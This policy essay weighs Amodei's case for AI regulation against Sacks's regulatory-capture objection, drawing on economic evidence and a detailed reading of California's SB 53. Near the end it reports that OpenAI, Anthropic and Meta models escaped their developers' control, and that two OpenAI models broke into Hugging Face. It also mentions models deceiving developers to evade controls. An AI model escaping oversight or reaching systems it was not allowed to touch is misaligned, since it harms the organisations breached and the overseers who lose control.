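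Under those terms, most open models would circulate freely, and a capable one could too once it had passed the test. But the test could amount to a ban on an open model that failed. A company with a closed model can respond to a bad result by monitoring customers or limiting access. An open-weight developer can do neither after release, and users can remove whatever safeguards it builds in. A dangerous capability that would only delay a closed model could therefore prevent an open one from being released. Amodei pointed to research by Anthropic and AE Studio on modular training as one possible way to make open weights safer.

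He also conceded that testing would work only if it were global and included China. Otherwise, American developers would have to pass the tests while anyone could still download untested Chinese models.

### How far open-weight models trail

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measures how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones by finding when a publicly available closed model first reached an open model's score. On 3 December the leading open-weight model was Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, with 337 points on an index compiled by the testing company Artificial Analysis. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier, and Claude Fable 5.2 led with 368 points. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

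The lag depends on when it is measured. K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on 4 November, and the lag will keep growing until a better open model appears. The lag at release has not shrunk steadily either. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind at its release in 2024, and K3 was 95 days behind in July 2026.

Other tests give longer lags. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, puts the gap at four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones. Developers can tune their models to questions they have seen, so the private tests may be the better guide. In October, before Moonshot published K3.1 Pro's weights, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* put the best open-weight model, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, six to seven months behind in cyber capabilities. Raschka also notes that companies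 may have reached these scores earlier with models they kept private.

Followers seem to need less compute than leaders did to reach similar capabilities. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5, released in January 2026, with 5.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about an eleventh of its estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5. K2.5 scored 148 on Epoch AI's capabilities index, while GPT-5, released less than six months earlier, scored 150. Epoch AI labels its GPT-5 compute estimate speculative, but even a large error would leave a wide gap in training compute between the two models.

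Open models' lag of three to six months weakens Amodei's claim that power stays roughly with the frontier companies. Those companies can charge a premium for a new capability only until an open model matches it. After that, the benefit goes to users and to the companies that rent out chips.

Because open-weight models lag behind, the leading companies still have the best systems to themselves for months at a time. That lead could matter a great deal in cyberattacks, or in AI research if each model speeds up work on the next, though it matters little to a business that wants cheaper customer service.

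It also stays short only as long as some well-funded company keeps giving away models that are expensive to make. Alibaba publishes the weights of some of its Qwen models but offered Qwen 3.6 Plus only through its own service, according to Epoch AI's data. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) treats the long-term future of open models as more a question of economics than of ability. Moonshot requires agreements with the companies that resell K3, which suggests that it also needs the weights to earn money.

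## Whether regulation protects incumbents or restrains them

Since open weights leave much of the power with whoever owns the chips, Amodei wants governments to set rules for the frontier companies. Sacks expects such rules to protect incumbents, the companies already established in a market. Economists have documented enough examples of this in other industries to make his suspicion reasonable.

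### Stigler's theory

The academic case for that suspicion dates from George Stigler's 1971 article *The theory of economic regulation*. Stigler, an economist at the University of Chicago, argued that an industry usually acquires its own regulation, which is "designed and operated primarily for its benefit." Carrigan and Coglianese, in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*, point out that he never used the phrase "regulatory capture" there, though readers have identified the article with the idea ever since.

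Stigler listed four ways an industry might want to use the government's power to compel people. The industry can ask for cash, limits on new competitors, measures against substitute products (butter producers would like to suppress margarine), or help in fixing prices. He thought every industry with enough political influence would try to control entry, because cash attracts newcomers who then claim a share of it. American quotas on imported oil cost consumers at least $5 billion a year in higher prices. The industry would have gained as much from $2.5 billion in cash, but the refiners would have had to share it with anyone who built a new refinery.

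He cited the airlines as an example. Congress created the Civil Aeronautics Board in 1938 to license them, and by 1971 it had not admitted a single new trunk line (a major long-distance carrier). *Against AI regulatory capture*, a 2026 opinion column in The Alpena News, puts the full period without a new trunk line at 40 years. In trucking, companies filed more than 5,000 applications a year for new licences, yet the number of licensed carriers kept falling while the freight they hauled grew greatly.

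Stigler also tested his theory on the weight limits that American states had set for trucks by the early 1930s, when railways were trying to hold off competition from the road. He compared the limits in 48 states with the number of trucks on farms, the average length of a rail journey and the quality of the roads. States allowed heavier trucks where farmers owned more of them and where long rail journeys made trucks less of a threat to the railways. But they also allowed heavier trucks where the roads could bear them, which is an ordinary public-interest reason. Together, the three factors explained about half of the variation in limits for four-wheel trucks. Organised interests shaped these rules, but the results don't show that they were the only influence. An essay in ProMarket lists overclaiming as the first of five core weaknesses in Stigler's article.

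### How rules come to favour large companies

Some compliance costs are about the same for companies of any size. If tests, lawyers and reports cost a developer $5 million a year, a startup with $10 million in annual revenue would spend half of it on compliance. Anthropic took in about $5 million every hour in the second quarter of 2026, based on its reported revenue.

Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) describes two cases from the work of the economist Sam Peltzman. American law requires drug companies to prove that new medicines are safe and effective, and large companies can bear the cost far better than small innovators. The Dodd-Frank reforms of 2010, which Congress passed to make banks safer, led many smaller banks to leave the business. Peltzman accepts that such rules may do good on balance, but they can protect incumbents even if nobody designed them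 to.

Miller made the same argument against Amodei in the Washington Examiner, writing that Anthropic can afford the staff to comply with a complex framework and a ten-person startup cannot. He compared the danger to brand-name drug companies designing an approval process so expensive that no generic drug could get through. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) raised a similar concern about certification, since the big AI companies already have the lawyers and staff for it.

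Approval also takes time. Stigler cited an estimate that natural gas sold across state lines cost 5 to 6% more than gas sold within a state, because of the administrative costs and delays of federal reviews. Delays are hardest on a new company, which has to pay its staff and rent chips before it has anything to sell, while an incumbent can keep earning from its previous model.

But the effect depends on which companies have to wait. On 3 December the best open-weight model was 93 days behind the first closed model to reach its level. Holding both models for 30 days before release would have left that gap unchanged, while holding only the closed one would have cut it to 63 days. A hold on frontier models alone would therefore help challengers in the market for released models, though the leader could still use its new model internally during the hold.

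Incumbents can also influence the standards themselves, because officials need advice from people who understand the technology. Peltzman thinks capture theory is strongest on this point. In his chapter of *George Stigler 50 Years Later* (2022), by Lancieri, Zingales and colleagues, he observes that industries often resist new regulation, as they did the labour reforms of the New Deal and the social regulation of the 1970s. Once an agency exists, however, companies learn to deal with it and play a prominent part in its work. Other organised groups can be heard too, so Peltzman describes the usual result as a negotiation among interests that always includes the industry.

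His version fits AI better than Stigler's does. Most of the industry was still trying to block state rules in early 2026, so it can hardly have acquired them for its own benefit. But a single company may want a rule that its competitors oppose. Lancieri and Zingales mention Hewlett-Packard, which pushed for stricter environmental controls to raise its rivals' costs.

### Sacks's accusations

Sacks accuses Anthropic of much the same thing. In October 2025, while he was still the White House AI czar, he replied to an X post by Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark that the company was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering." *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering* (Pietsch, 2025) reports that he also called Anthropic "principally responsible for the state regulatory frenzy that is damaging the startup ecosystem." Others in the administration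 had made similar charges. In February 2025, according to Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment*, Vice President JD Vance suggested that AI companies asking for regulation might just want to crush future competitors.

The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"* reported that Clark found the attack "perplexing". He argued that simple rules with thresholds to protect startups could benefit "the entire ecosystem", and compared the disclosures Anthropic wanted to the labels on food and medicine. A label costs something to produce, but a company that only has to publish information can sell without waiting for permission.

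By August 2026 the argument was about testing models before release, where the comparison with labels no longer works. According to Kahn, Sacks wrote that a "DMV for AI" would "create long queues as AI models wait for testing and approval". Sacks added that it would "handicap the U.S. relative to China, which will not adopt the same constraints."

Sacks's two complaints are consistent only if American challengers also have to wait in the queue. Anthropic could then gain at home while the country lost ground to Chinese developers, who would not have to wait. If only frontier companies had to wait, the queue would slow Anthropic rather than protect it. The objection about China would then be stronger, because a delay that lets American challengers catch up also helps Moonshot and other Chinese developers.

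Kahn answers that China already has some AI laws stricter than America's, on data labelling and on identifying AI-generated content. These laws show that China is willing to regulate AI, but not that it would delay a powerful model for safety tests, which is what Sacks doubts. Kahn also notes that the United States won the Cold War with fairly strict rules on nuclear material. A country can therefore have safety rules and still win a technological contest, though the example doesn't show how much delay the United States could accept without losing its lead in AI. Kahn suggests that Washington could exempt models built specifically for national security, but adds that this is probably a bad idea. Amodei had conceded in July that testing would work only if China took part.

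In September, Sacks proposed an alternative to an agency. Constantin (2026), in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*, reports that he told the two companies to slow down voluntarily if they wished. He rejected their request for relief from antitrust law, saying that such relief would let them "form a cartel", and argued that product liability and market pressure already discipline them. Liability avoids queues for approval because courts act only after a product has caused harm. That also makes it a poor remedy for a disaster whose damages no company could pay. Liability can also favour incumbents, since a large company can survive a lawsuit that would bankrupt a startup.

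### Courts and mob justice

Amodei compared regulation with courts, and its absence with mob justice, because he thinks people who equate regulation with capture "often underrate the decentralizing power of objective and fair institutional processes." A court is supposed to decide by law and evidence rather than by who is strong or popular, which is presumably what Amodei meant by vesting power "in ideas rather than people." Without a regulator, the heads of a few companies decide whether their own models are safe enough to release. A regulator could hold them all to the same published standard.

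For that to work, the standard has to be public and general, because a company cannot easily show that officials have treated it unfairly if it doesn't know what standard they applied to others. The government has kept the White House's framework for testing AI models secret. Transformer's *A secret AI framework won't work* objects that "in a democracy, the rules are public." The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, has filed freedom of information requests for the text, and a group of Democratic senators has demanded access.

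A judge also has to be independent of both sides. An AI regulator would face pressure from the president who appoints its leaders and from the companies it oversees, which can offer its staff well-paid jobs later. Peltzman lists future employment among the ways an industry rewards officials who help it. Using an outside evaluator doesn't necessarily end disputes about independence either. Constantin reports that Sacks has questioned the independence of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models.

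The right to appeal also matters, and it is harder to provide in AI. If competitors overtake a model within three months, a year-long appeal is of little use to the company that built it. The delay would hurt a startup more than a company with other products to sell.

Even with all these safeguards, the comparison with a trial has a weakness. Both sides in a trial appear before the judge, but a regulator regularly meets the companies it oversees and can't hear from startups that don't exist yet. The Civil Aeronautics Board was a formal institution that considered applications, and it still kept newcomers out. This was partly because a new airline needed what Stigler called a "certificate of convenience and necessity", so the board had to judge whether the public needed another airline at all. Testing whether a model can help someone build a biological weapon doesn't require judging how many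 AI companies there should be.

In December 2026 Amodei granted that regulatory capture happens in some industries but said that people misapply the idea to AI. He has a point about rules that test for a specific danger and exempt smaller companies, since the board's licensing of would-be trunk airlines did neither. But whether AI is an exception depends on how governments write and run the rules, and the secrecy of the White House framework is some reason to doubt that it will be.

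Kahn supports Amodei with examples from everyday industries. He repeats computer scientist Stuart Russell's quip that a San Francisco sandwich shop must meet more legal requirements than the leading AI companies, and says this is still true at the federal level. Yet the city has more than 3,000 restaurants. Kahn admits that chains probably comply more easily than family businesses and that the rules somewhat limit the number of restaurants, but he thinks the public is better off with food safety laws.

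Restaurants are cheap to open, however, so the industry can stay competitive under rules that might end competition where entry is already difficult. The car industry, Kahn's other example, is closer to AI because it also has very high fixed costs. He says regulation is not the main reason the car industry is concentrated. That is plausible, but it doesn't show how much regulation added to the concentration. Studies of what happened when a particular rule took effect are better evidence.

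### A privacy law that applied to everyone

*Privacy & market concentration* (Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg, 2022) examines how the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) affected vendors that supply websites with services such as advertising, hosting and visitor statistics. The GDPR limits how companies use personal data. The EU began enforcing it on 25 May 2018, with fines of up to 4% of a company's worldwide revenue.

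They loaded the home pages of more than 27,000 popular websites 14 times between May and December 2018 and recorded which vendors each page contacted. Their connection made the browser appear to be in France. One week after the deadline, the average website had cut its vendors by about 15%, from 14.5 to 12.4. Websites were more likely to keep the largest vendors, so concentration in the vendor market rose by 17%. Google and Facebook accounted for most of that increase.

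The overall effect had disappeared by the end of the year. In advertising, which regulators had scrutinised most, concentration had risen by 25% in the first week and was still 6% above its original level in December. The researchers had no control group, because websites outside Europe also changed their behaviour, and they took only one measurement before the deadline. Vendor use had been growing for years, so the later figures may reflect that growth as well as the law. Regulators issued no fines in this industry until the end of 2020, which may have encouraged websites to return to their earlier practices. The initial drop is easier to attribute to the law, since three quarters of it came within two days of the deadline.

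Compliance costs for small vendors don't explain this result well, since the websites decided which vendors to drop. Johnson and colleagues suggest that customers may prefer large vendors for their better products or because they seem less of a legal risk. The same could happen with AI even if the law exempts small developers. A bank might prefer a model that has passed a government test to one from a startup that never had to take it, especially if the bank is liable for what the model does.

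The law also created demand for vendors that help websites with privacy compliance. Use of these vendors more than doubled, while use of every other category of vendor declined at first. Mandatory tests for AI might likewise create work for new, independent testing companies, but that wouldn't produce more competitors to OpenAI or Anthropic.

### A French line at 50 employees

Unlike the privacy law, Amodei's preferred rules exempt smaller companies. Politics can favour small companies, as Stigler himself found in the oil import quotas of 1959. The smallest refineries received quotas equal to 11.4% of the oil they used, and the largest received 3.8%. He explained that small companies have more influence over political decisions than over an unregulated market.

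French labour law gives better evidence of what a size threshold does. A company with 50 or more employees must set up a works council and a health and safety committee, and report detailed information on its staff to the labour ministry, among other duties. Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen (2016), in *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution*, estimated the cost from data on French companies between 1995 and 2007. In their model, a company's profit is

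αf(n) − wn, with up to 49 employees

αf(n) − τwn − F, with 50 or more

Here n is the number of employees, w is the wage, and αf(n) is the company's output, where α is the manager's ability. The duties add a fixed cost, F, and multiply the cost of each employee by τ. The manager chooses the number of employees that gives the highest profit.

Without such a threshold, the number of companies normally falls smoothly as size increases. The French figures show a bulge just below 50 employees and a sharp drop at 50. They also show fewer large companies than the smooth pattern would predict, and the researchers used the size of that shortfall to estimate τ at about 1.023, equivalent to a 2.3% tax on labour. Because this equivalent tax applies to the whole workforce, hiring the 50th employee costs about 2.15 salaries (50 × 1.023 − 49), excluding any fixed cost.

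Small companies benefited most. Garicano and colleagues estimate that their profits rose by about 7%, while wages and the profits of large companies fell by more than 1%. The country as a whole lost the equivalent of 3.4% of GDP because productive companies stayed too small and more people were out of work. The loss would have been 1.3% if wages could fall freely. These estimates depend on the model, but the bulge in the number of companies just below 50 employees is visible in the raw data.

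The French results support Amodei's claim that a rule can burden large companies and favour smaller ones. But his proposals might help challengers less. Small French companies gained because the law reduced demand for workers, which lowered wages. Safety rules for frontier companies would make chips or researchers cheaper only if they led those companies to buy fewer chips or hire fewer people.

A threshold could also discourage the companies most likely to challenge the leaders. A French company can do well with 49 employees, but an AI company cannot reach the frontier while staying small. An ambitious AI company would therefore probably accept the extra duties, while one content to sell cheaper models might stop just below the threshold.

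### Which features matter

A rule is most likely to protect incumbents when officials decide who may enter the market and existing companies can argue that the market needs no more competitors. Tests for a particular danger give officials less room to keep competitors out, provided the standard doesn't require methods that only the incumbents use. A fixed deadline for decisions would also keep slow reviews from becoming a barrier to entry.

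Exemptions can spare challengers most of the compliance costs, but the increase in duties at the threshold should be small. The French duties applied to the whole workforce at once. Duties that increase gradually with a model's capability would give a growing company less reason to stop growing. Amodei's idea of stricter tests for frontier models than for weaker ones could work this way. Lawmakers would also have to update any threshold set in FLOP, because ordinary companies use more compute every year. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) reports that Sacks raised this objection in October against a draft federal bill.

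Exempt companies might still lose customers who want a tested product. A cheap voluntary test could help these companies, but it would have to stay voluntary, and Sacks doubts that such standards would.

Finally, it matters how easily a government can remove a rule that has gone wrong. Peltzman worked in the Nixon administration in 1970 and 1971 on a plan to let trucks and railways compete more freely. Gerald Ford, then the House Republican leader, killed it because truckers and their union were lobbying members of Congress in almost every district. As president in 1975, with inflation rising and railways failing, Ford asked for a bill within 18 months. All the reforms in the 1971 plan became law within five years, and transport prices fell. If an AI law expired unless Congress renewed it, the companies that benefited from it would have to persuade Congress to keep it, and its removal would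 not have to wait for a crisis.

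## Who California's SB 53 covers and who it exempts

SB 53 requires certain developers to publish information, report serious incidents and protect employees who raise concerns. It has no equivalent of the Civil Aeronautics Board's certificate, so no official decides whether California needs another AI company, and developers can release models without waiting for approval. *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis for legislators by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, calls this "a very light-touch approach" that is much narrower than SB 1047.

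Amodei cited SB 53 in August as a law that exempts smaller companies. Kahn paraphrased him as saying that many of the rules Anthropic favoured exempt companies below a certain revenue or training cost, or apply only to the most advanced models. SB 53 sets thresholds for compute and revenue, but only companies below the compute threshold are exempt from all its requirements.

### The two lines

AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in a database of AI laws, reproduces the enacted text. The law defines a foundation model as one that is trained on broad data, designed for general output and adaptable to many tasks. A frontier model is a foundation model whose training took more than 10²⁶ operations. The count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material changes by the developer, so a company cannot stay below the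 threshold by moving computation to later stages of training.

A frontier developer is anyone who has trained a frontier model or started to train one. The definition includes compute that the developer "intends to use", so a company can have legal duties as soon as it starts a large training run, long before it has a product.

A large frontier developer is a frontier developer whose gross revenue exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year. The total includes the revenue of affiliates, which are companies that control the developer, that it controls, or that share a controlling owner with it. Because SpaceX owns xAI, their revenues count together. An investor that holds a stake without control is not an affiliate, so a startup can take money from a very large company without adding that company's revenue to its own.

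A startup that fine-tunes someone else's open-weight model probably stays outside the law. The definition of a frontier developer depends on the compute the developer itself has used or plans to use, and fine-tuning usually takes a small fraction of the compute used in the original training run. The wording leaves some doubt because the compute counted for the model also includes the original run. This matters for challengers because building on open weights is their cheapest way to offer a strong model.

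### What each developer must do

Most of the duties concern "catastrophic risk". The law defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. A fall in a company's share price does not count as property damage. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, escaping the control of its developer or user, or acting without meaningful human oversight in a way that amounts to a cyberattack or to a crime such as murder, extortion or theft.

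A developer with no frontier model has no duties under the law. The table shows the duties of frontier developers above and below the law's revenue threshold.

| Duty | Frontier developer with revenue of $500 million or less | Large frontier developer |
|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | None | Publish it, follow it and review it every year |
| Transparency report for each new or substantially modified frontier model | Basic facts about the model | Basic facts, plus summaries of risk assessments and of outside evaluators' involvement |
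| Critical safety incidents | Report within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Same |
| Risks from the company's internal use of its models | None | Send the state a summary every three months, or on another reasonable schedule |
| False or misleading statements | Banned on catastrophic risk | Banned on catastrophic risk and on compliance with the framework |
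| Whistleblowers | No retaliation or gagging, and notice of employees' rights | Same, plus an anonymous internal channel |
| Civil penalty | None | Up to $1 million per violation |

The most demanding item is the safety framework, in which a large developer explains how it decides that a capability is dangerous, what it does in response, how it uses outside assessors and how it guards unreleased weights against theft. The state sets no minimum standard for any of this, but a company that breaks its own framework can be fined. A company that makes a material change to its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. Vague frameworks are harder to break, so these rules encourage cautious drafting more than cautious development.

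The basic transparency report is much easier to produce. It gives the developer's website and contact details, along with the model's release date, languages, output types, intended uses and any general restrictions on use. Companies routinely put most of this on a product page, and a developer can include it in a longer document it publishes anyway. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* also notes that the duty to publish this report applies to all frontier developers, not only the large ones.

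Incident reports and summaries of internal risks go to California's Office of Emergency Services. They are exempt from public records requests, so competitors and customers do not see them.

SB 53's whistleblower rules protect only "covered employees", whose work includes assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Winshell (2025) reports in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments narrowed eligibility. An engineer who finds a danger outside their own job would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which SB 53 leaves in place.

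### Whether the exemption is complete

Amodei's description is accurate for companies that have never started to train a model above the compute line. They have no duties under the law, whatever their revenue. The compute line avoids "burdening smaller companies behind the frontier", as the legislature wrote in the law's findings that it wanted to do.

SB 53's revenue threshold gives only a partial exemption. A company that trains a frontier model and has less than $500 million in revenue is exempt from the requirements for the framework, the risk summaries and the anonymous channel. It still has to publish the basic report, report critical incidents, avoid false statements about catastrophic risk and follow the whistleblower rules. If Amodei meant that SB 53 fully exempts all companies below $500 million, he overstated the exemption. Unlike SB 1047, SB 53 has no training-cost threshold.

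His description is more accurate on enforcement, because the penalty clause applies only to large frontier developers. California's Attorney General can sue one of them for failing to publish or send a required document, making a banned statement, failing to report an incident or failing to follow its own framework. The fine depends on the severity of the violation. A smaller frontier developer that fails to report an incident breaks the law, but SB 53 provides no fine for it.

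A covered employee of any frontier developer, including a smaller one, can sue over retaliation and ask a judge for a temporary order while the case continues. Once the employee has shown that whistleblowing contributed to a dismissal, for example, the developer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. An employee who wins can also recover legal fees. SB 53 also leaves remedies under other laws intact, so a smaller developer may still face other claims.

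The fines are small for the companies that do face them. The maximum fine of $1 million equals about 12 minutes of Anthropic's revenue in the second quarter of 2026. A company that broke the law repeatedly could owe several fines, and the publicity from a state lawsuit might hurt it more than the fines.

### Two models and two companies

Engineers can estimate the compute for a training run from the size of the model and the amount of text:

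C ≈ 6 × N × D

C is the compute in FLOP, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. For each token, each parameter is used in about two operations (a multiplication and an addition) when the model makes its prediction. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more. For models that use only part of their network for each token, N includes only the active parameters.

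A model with 400 billion active parameters and 50 trillion training tokens uses

6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (5 × 10¹³) = 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP

and is above the line. A model with 200 billion active parameters and 20 trillion tokens uses

6 × (2 × 10¹¹) × (2 × 10¹³) = 2.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP

which is about a quarter of the way to the line. The next table applies the law to a company that has trained only one of these models.

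| Training compute | Annual revenue of $80 million | Annual revenue of $2 billion |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP | Frontier developer: basic report, incident reports and whistleblower rules, but no civil penalty | Large frontier developer: all duties, with fines of up to $1 million per violation |
| 2.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP | No duties | No duties |

Under SB 53, a company with $2 billion in revenue can have no duties while a company with $80 million in revenue and a larger model has several. This makes sense for a law about dangerous capabilities, since a law meant to restrain corporate power would probably cover the company with more revenue.

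The formula covers only the original training run, but the legal count also includes later training. A model that used 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP in its original run would become a frontier model if reinforcement learning added slightly more than 10²⁵.

A company with $80 million in annual revenue would find the larger model hard to pay for. An Nvidia H100 can perform roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second, and developers might achieve 40% of that in practice. At that rate, training the model would take about 83 million chip-hours, or $167 million at the $2 an hour that Hyperstack charges. That is about twice the company's annual revenue, and it doesn't include staff or failed experiments. Frontier developers below the revenue threshold are therefore likely to be startups with rich investors. There are few of them, but they include the companies with the best chance of catching the leaders.

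### How a fixed compute line ages

Deciding which models the law should cover is difficult even at a single moment. The Center for Data Innovation's *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* (2026) warns that an overly broad definition imposes unnecessary regulation on relatively benign models. As computing gets cheaper, a definition that suits one year can also become too broad later, even if the law doesn't change.

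Korinek and Vipra's growth rates for training compute and spending imply that the price per operation falls by about 24% a year. On the same assumptions as before, a training run of exactly 10²⁶ FLOP costs about $139 million now. At that rate of decline, it would cost about $34 million in five years, which many more companies could afford.

Companies behind the frontier are also increasing their compute. If the developer of the 2.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP model used four times as much each year, roughly the pace Epoch AI estimates for the frontier, it would reach California's threshold in about a year. At the same pace, successors to Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 would reach it in early 2028. The leading companies would be using more compute by then too, so a growing number of companies would become "frontier developers" without getting any closer to the frontier.

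A developer whose training compute grows fourfold a year passes 10²⁵ FLOP about 20 months before it passes SB 53's threshold of 10²⁶. Sacks's objection in October to a federal draft with a threshold of 10²⁵, which 24/7 Wall St. reported, is therefore much stronger than the same objection would be to SB 53 today.

SB 53's compute threshold can also miss capable models, because developers are learning to do more with less compute. Epoch AI speculatively estimates that training GPT-5 took roughly 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP. If the estimate is right, GPT-5 was below the threshold when it was OpenAI's leading model, and OpenAI would have duties under SB 53 only because of other, larger training runs. Kimi K2.5, which nearly matched GPT-5, used about a seventeenth of the compute at which SB 53 begins to apply. Distillation adds to the problem, because the law's rules for counting compute do not mention the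 compute that went into a stronger model whose outputs a developer uses as training data.

The legislature foresaw part of the problem, noting in its findings that models from smaller companies, or from behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future, and that California may then need more legislation. By 1 January 2027, and every year after, the state's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definitions of frontier model, frontier developer and large frontier developer. The department cannot change the thresholds itself. The legislature would have to pass an amendment, and companies on either side of the thresholds could lobby over it.

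The law could instead define the frontier relative to the largest training run so far, for example as any model trained with at least a tenth as much compute. The threshold would then rise automatically, and the number of covered companies might stay fairly steady. But developers would need to know how much compute their competitors had used, which most keep private. SB 53 instructs the department to prefer definitions that are simple, that outsiders can verify and that let a developer tell before training whether the law will apply. Those criteria favour a fixed number that the legislature updates often.

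The revenue threshold has its own weaknesses. It does not rise with inflation, so over time it will cover companies that are smaller in real terms. It also lags behind fast growth because it uses the previous calendar year's revenue. A startup that went from $100 million to $1 billion in one year would not become a large frontier developer until the following January.

### New York and Illinois

Two other states have copied much of California's design. One is New York, whose RAISE Act also uses 10²⁶ FLOP to define a frontier model. Its main duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), and begin on 1 January 2027. Developers must report a critical incident within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. Fines reach $1 million for a first violation.

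MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* describes the definitions, requirements and enforcement in Illinois's SB 315 as nearly identical to those in the California and New York laws. The main difference is that Illinois also requires large frontier developers to pay for independent audits. Supporters had sought audits in California and New York too, but legislators there removed them.

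Similar thresholds let a growing company work out whether it is covered once instead of three times. The similarity may not extend much further. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison that runs to June 2026, finds that American states still disagree on key definitions and on scope.

All three states have also prepared for federal rules. Morrison Foerster's *States Build Regulatory Interoperability into Frontier AI Laws* (2026) explains that developers can meet some state duties by following a substantially equivalent federal standard. In California this applies to incident reports, and only once the Office of Emergency Services approves the federal standard. A company could then avoid sending different reports about the same incident to several governments.

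Illinois's audits make the revenue threshold more important. In California, crossing $500 million mostly means writing and publishing more documents. In Illinois, it will also mean paying an outside auditor every year, starting in 2028 according to the same law firm's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). That cost is unlikely to stop a company with half a billion dollars in revenue from growing.

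### The first year

SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and most of the official evidence about it is still to come. From 1 January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must publish an annual summary of incident reports, and the Attorney General must publish one of whistleblower reports. Both summaries will be anonymized and combined, so they may show how many incidents developers reported but not which companies reported them.

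Researchers broadly favour the approach. In *Trust but Verify*, a report from the Carnegie Endowment, Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) call SB 53 "a critical first step". They describe a bargain in which companies design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, while public bodies check the companies' claims. They consider the system for checking unfinished, because California still needs better ways to evaluate models and must ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents. They also expect the choice of which companies to cover to shape the state's policy for years.

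After completing their work on the report, two of its authors joined organisations with a direct interest in its findings. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar joined Anthropic, and Michael Chen joined the Office of Emergency Services. Their moves show how few experts there are for regulators and frontier companies to recruit, but do not discredit the findings.

John Bailey of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank that generally favours free markets, also supports the basic design. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) argues that mandatory transparency is the right starting point when a technology changes too fast for detailed rules to keep up.

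Another AEI researcher estimated the cost of complying with a similar law, New York's RAISE Act, by asking leading language models to read the bill and predict how many hours a frontier company would need. The predictions ranged from 1,070 to 2,810 hours for the first year, or very roughly one full-time employee. At an assumed $200 an hour, that is $214,000 to $562,000.

This is weak evidence because the models were predicting the work, not measuring it, and the researcher thought official estimates for other AI bills might be too low. The estimate was also for an earlier version of the New York bill, which, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), would have banned the release of models that posed certain risks. SB 53 contains no such ban. According to California's findings, the major developers were already publishing safety frameworks voluntarily, so the extra work for them should be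 smaller than for a company that had none.

Even if the true cost were ten times the upper figure, it would be about $5.6 million, or 1.1% of revenue for a company just above the $500 million line. The larger model in the example costs about 30 times as much to train. Sacks's claim that state laws are damaging startups is therefore hard to apply to SB 53, which exempts nearly all startups and requires little of the rest. The low cost also weakens Amodei's example, because the exemption saves challengers little money and the duties cost too little to slow a frontier company down.

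The law's main test so far came in July, when two OpenAI models escaped and broke into Hugging Face. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, reports that the episode triggered none of the law's disclosure rules. Anthropic and Meta revealed similar escapes a few days later, and those did not trigger the rules either.

A break-in that exposes another company's data can easily fall outside SB 53's definition of a critical safety incident. Theft of a model's weights and loss of control over a model count only if someone is injured or killed. Other harm counts if it results from a catastrophic risk, which has a threshold of 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. A model deceiving its developer to get around controls counts only if this materially increases catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it.

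OpenAI had opposed SB 53, but in August it asked California to extend the law to models still in training or evaluation. Developers would have to monitor these models for conduct that could get past another organisation's security and expose its confidential information. OpenAI also wanted stronger cybersecurity requirements throughout development.

Such monitoring would probably cost much more than publishing a report, so the exemptions would matter more. If California required it of every frontier developer, a startup training its first very large model would have to pay for it before earning anything from that model. A requirement limited to large frontier developers would still have covered all three companies that disclosed escapes in the summer.

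## How Anthropic came to support SB 53

SB 53 was State Senator Scott Wiener's second attempt at an AI safety law. His first, SB 1047, was stricter. In 2024 Anthropic asked for large changes to that bill, got many of them, and gave the amended bill qualified support, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it.

### What SB 1047 would have required

SB 1047 would have applied to models that took more than 10²⁶ FLOP and more than $100 million of computing power to train. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) summarised the bill's main requirements in a July 2025 analysis. Before training a model, developers would have had to write a safety and security protocol and make sure they could shut the model down. Before releasing it, they would have had to assess the risks and put reasonable safeguards in place, subject to outside audits. The bill would also have banned the release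 or use of models that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophic harm, and created a state board to oversee developers.

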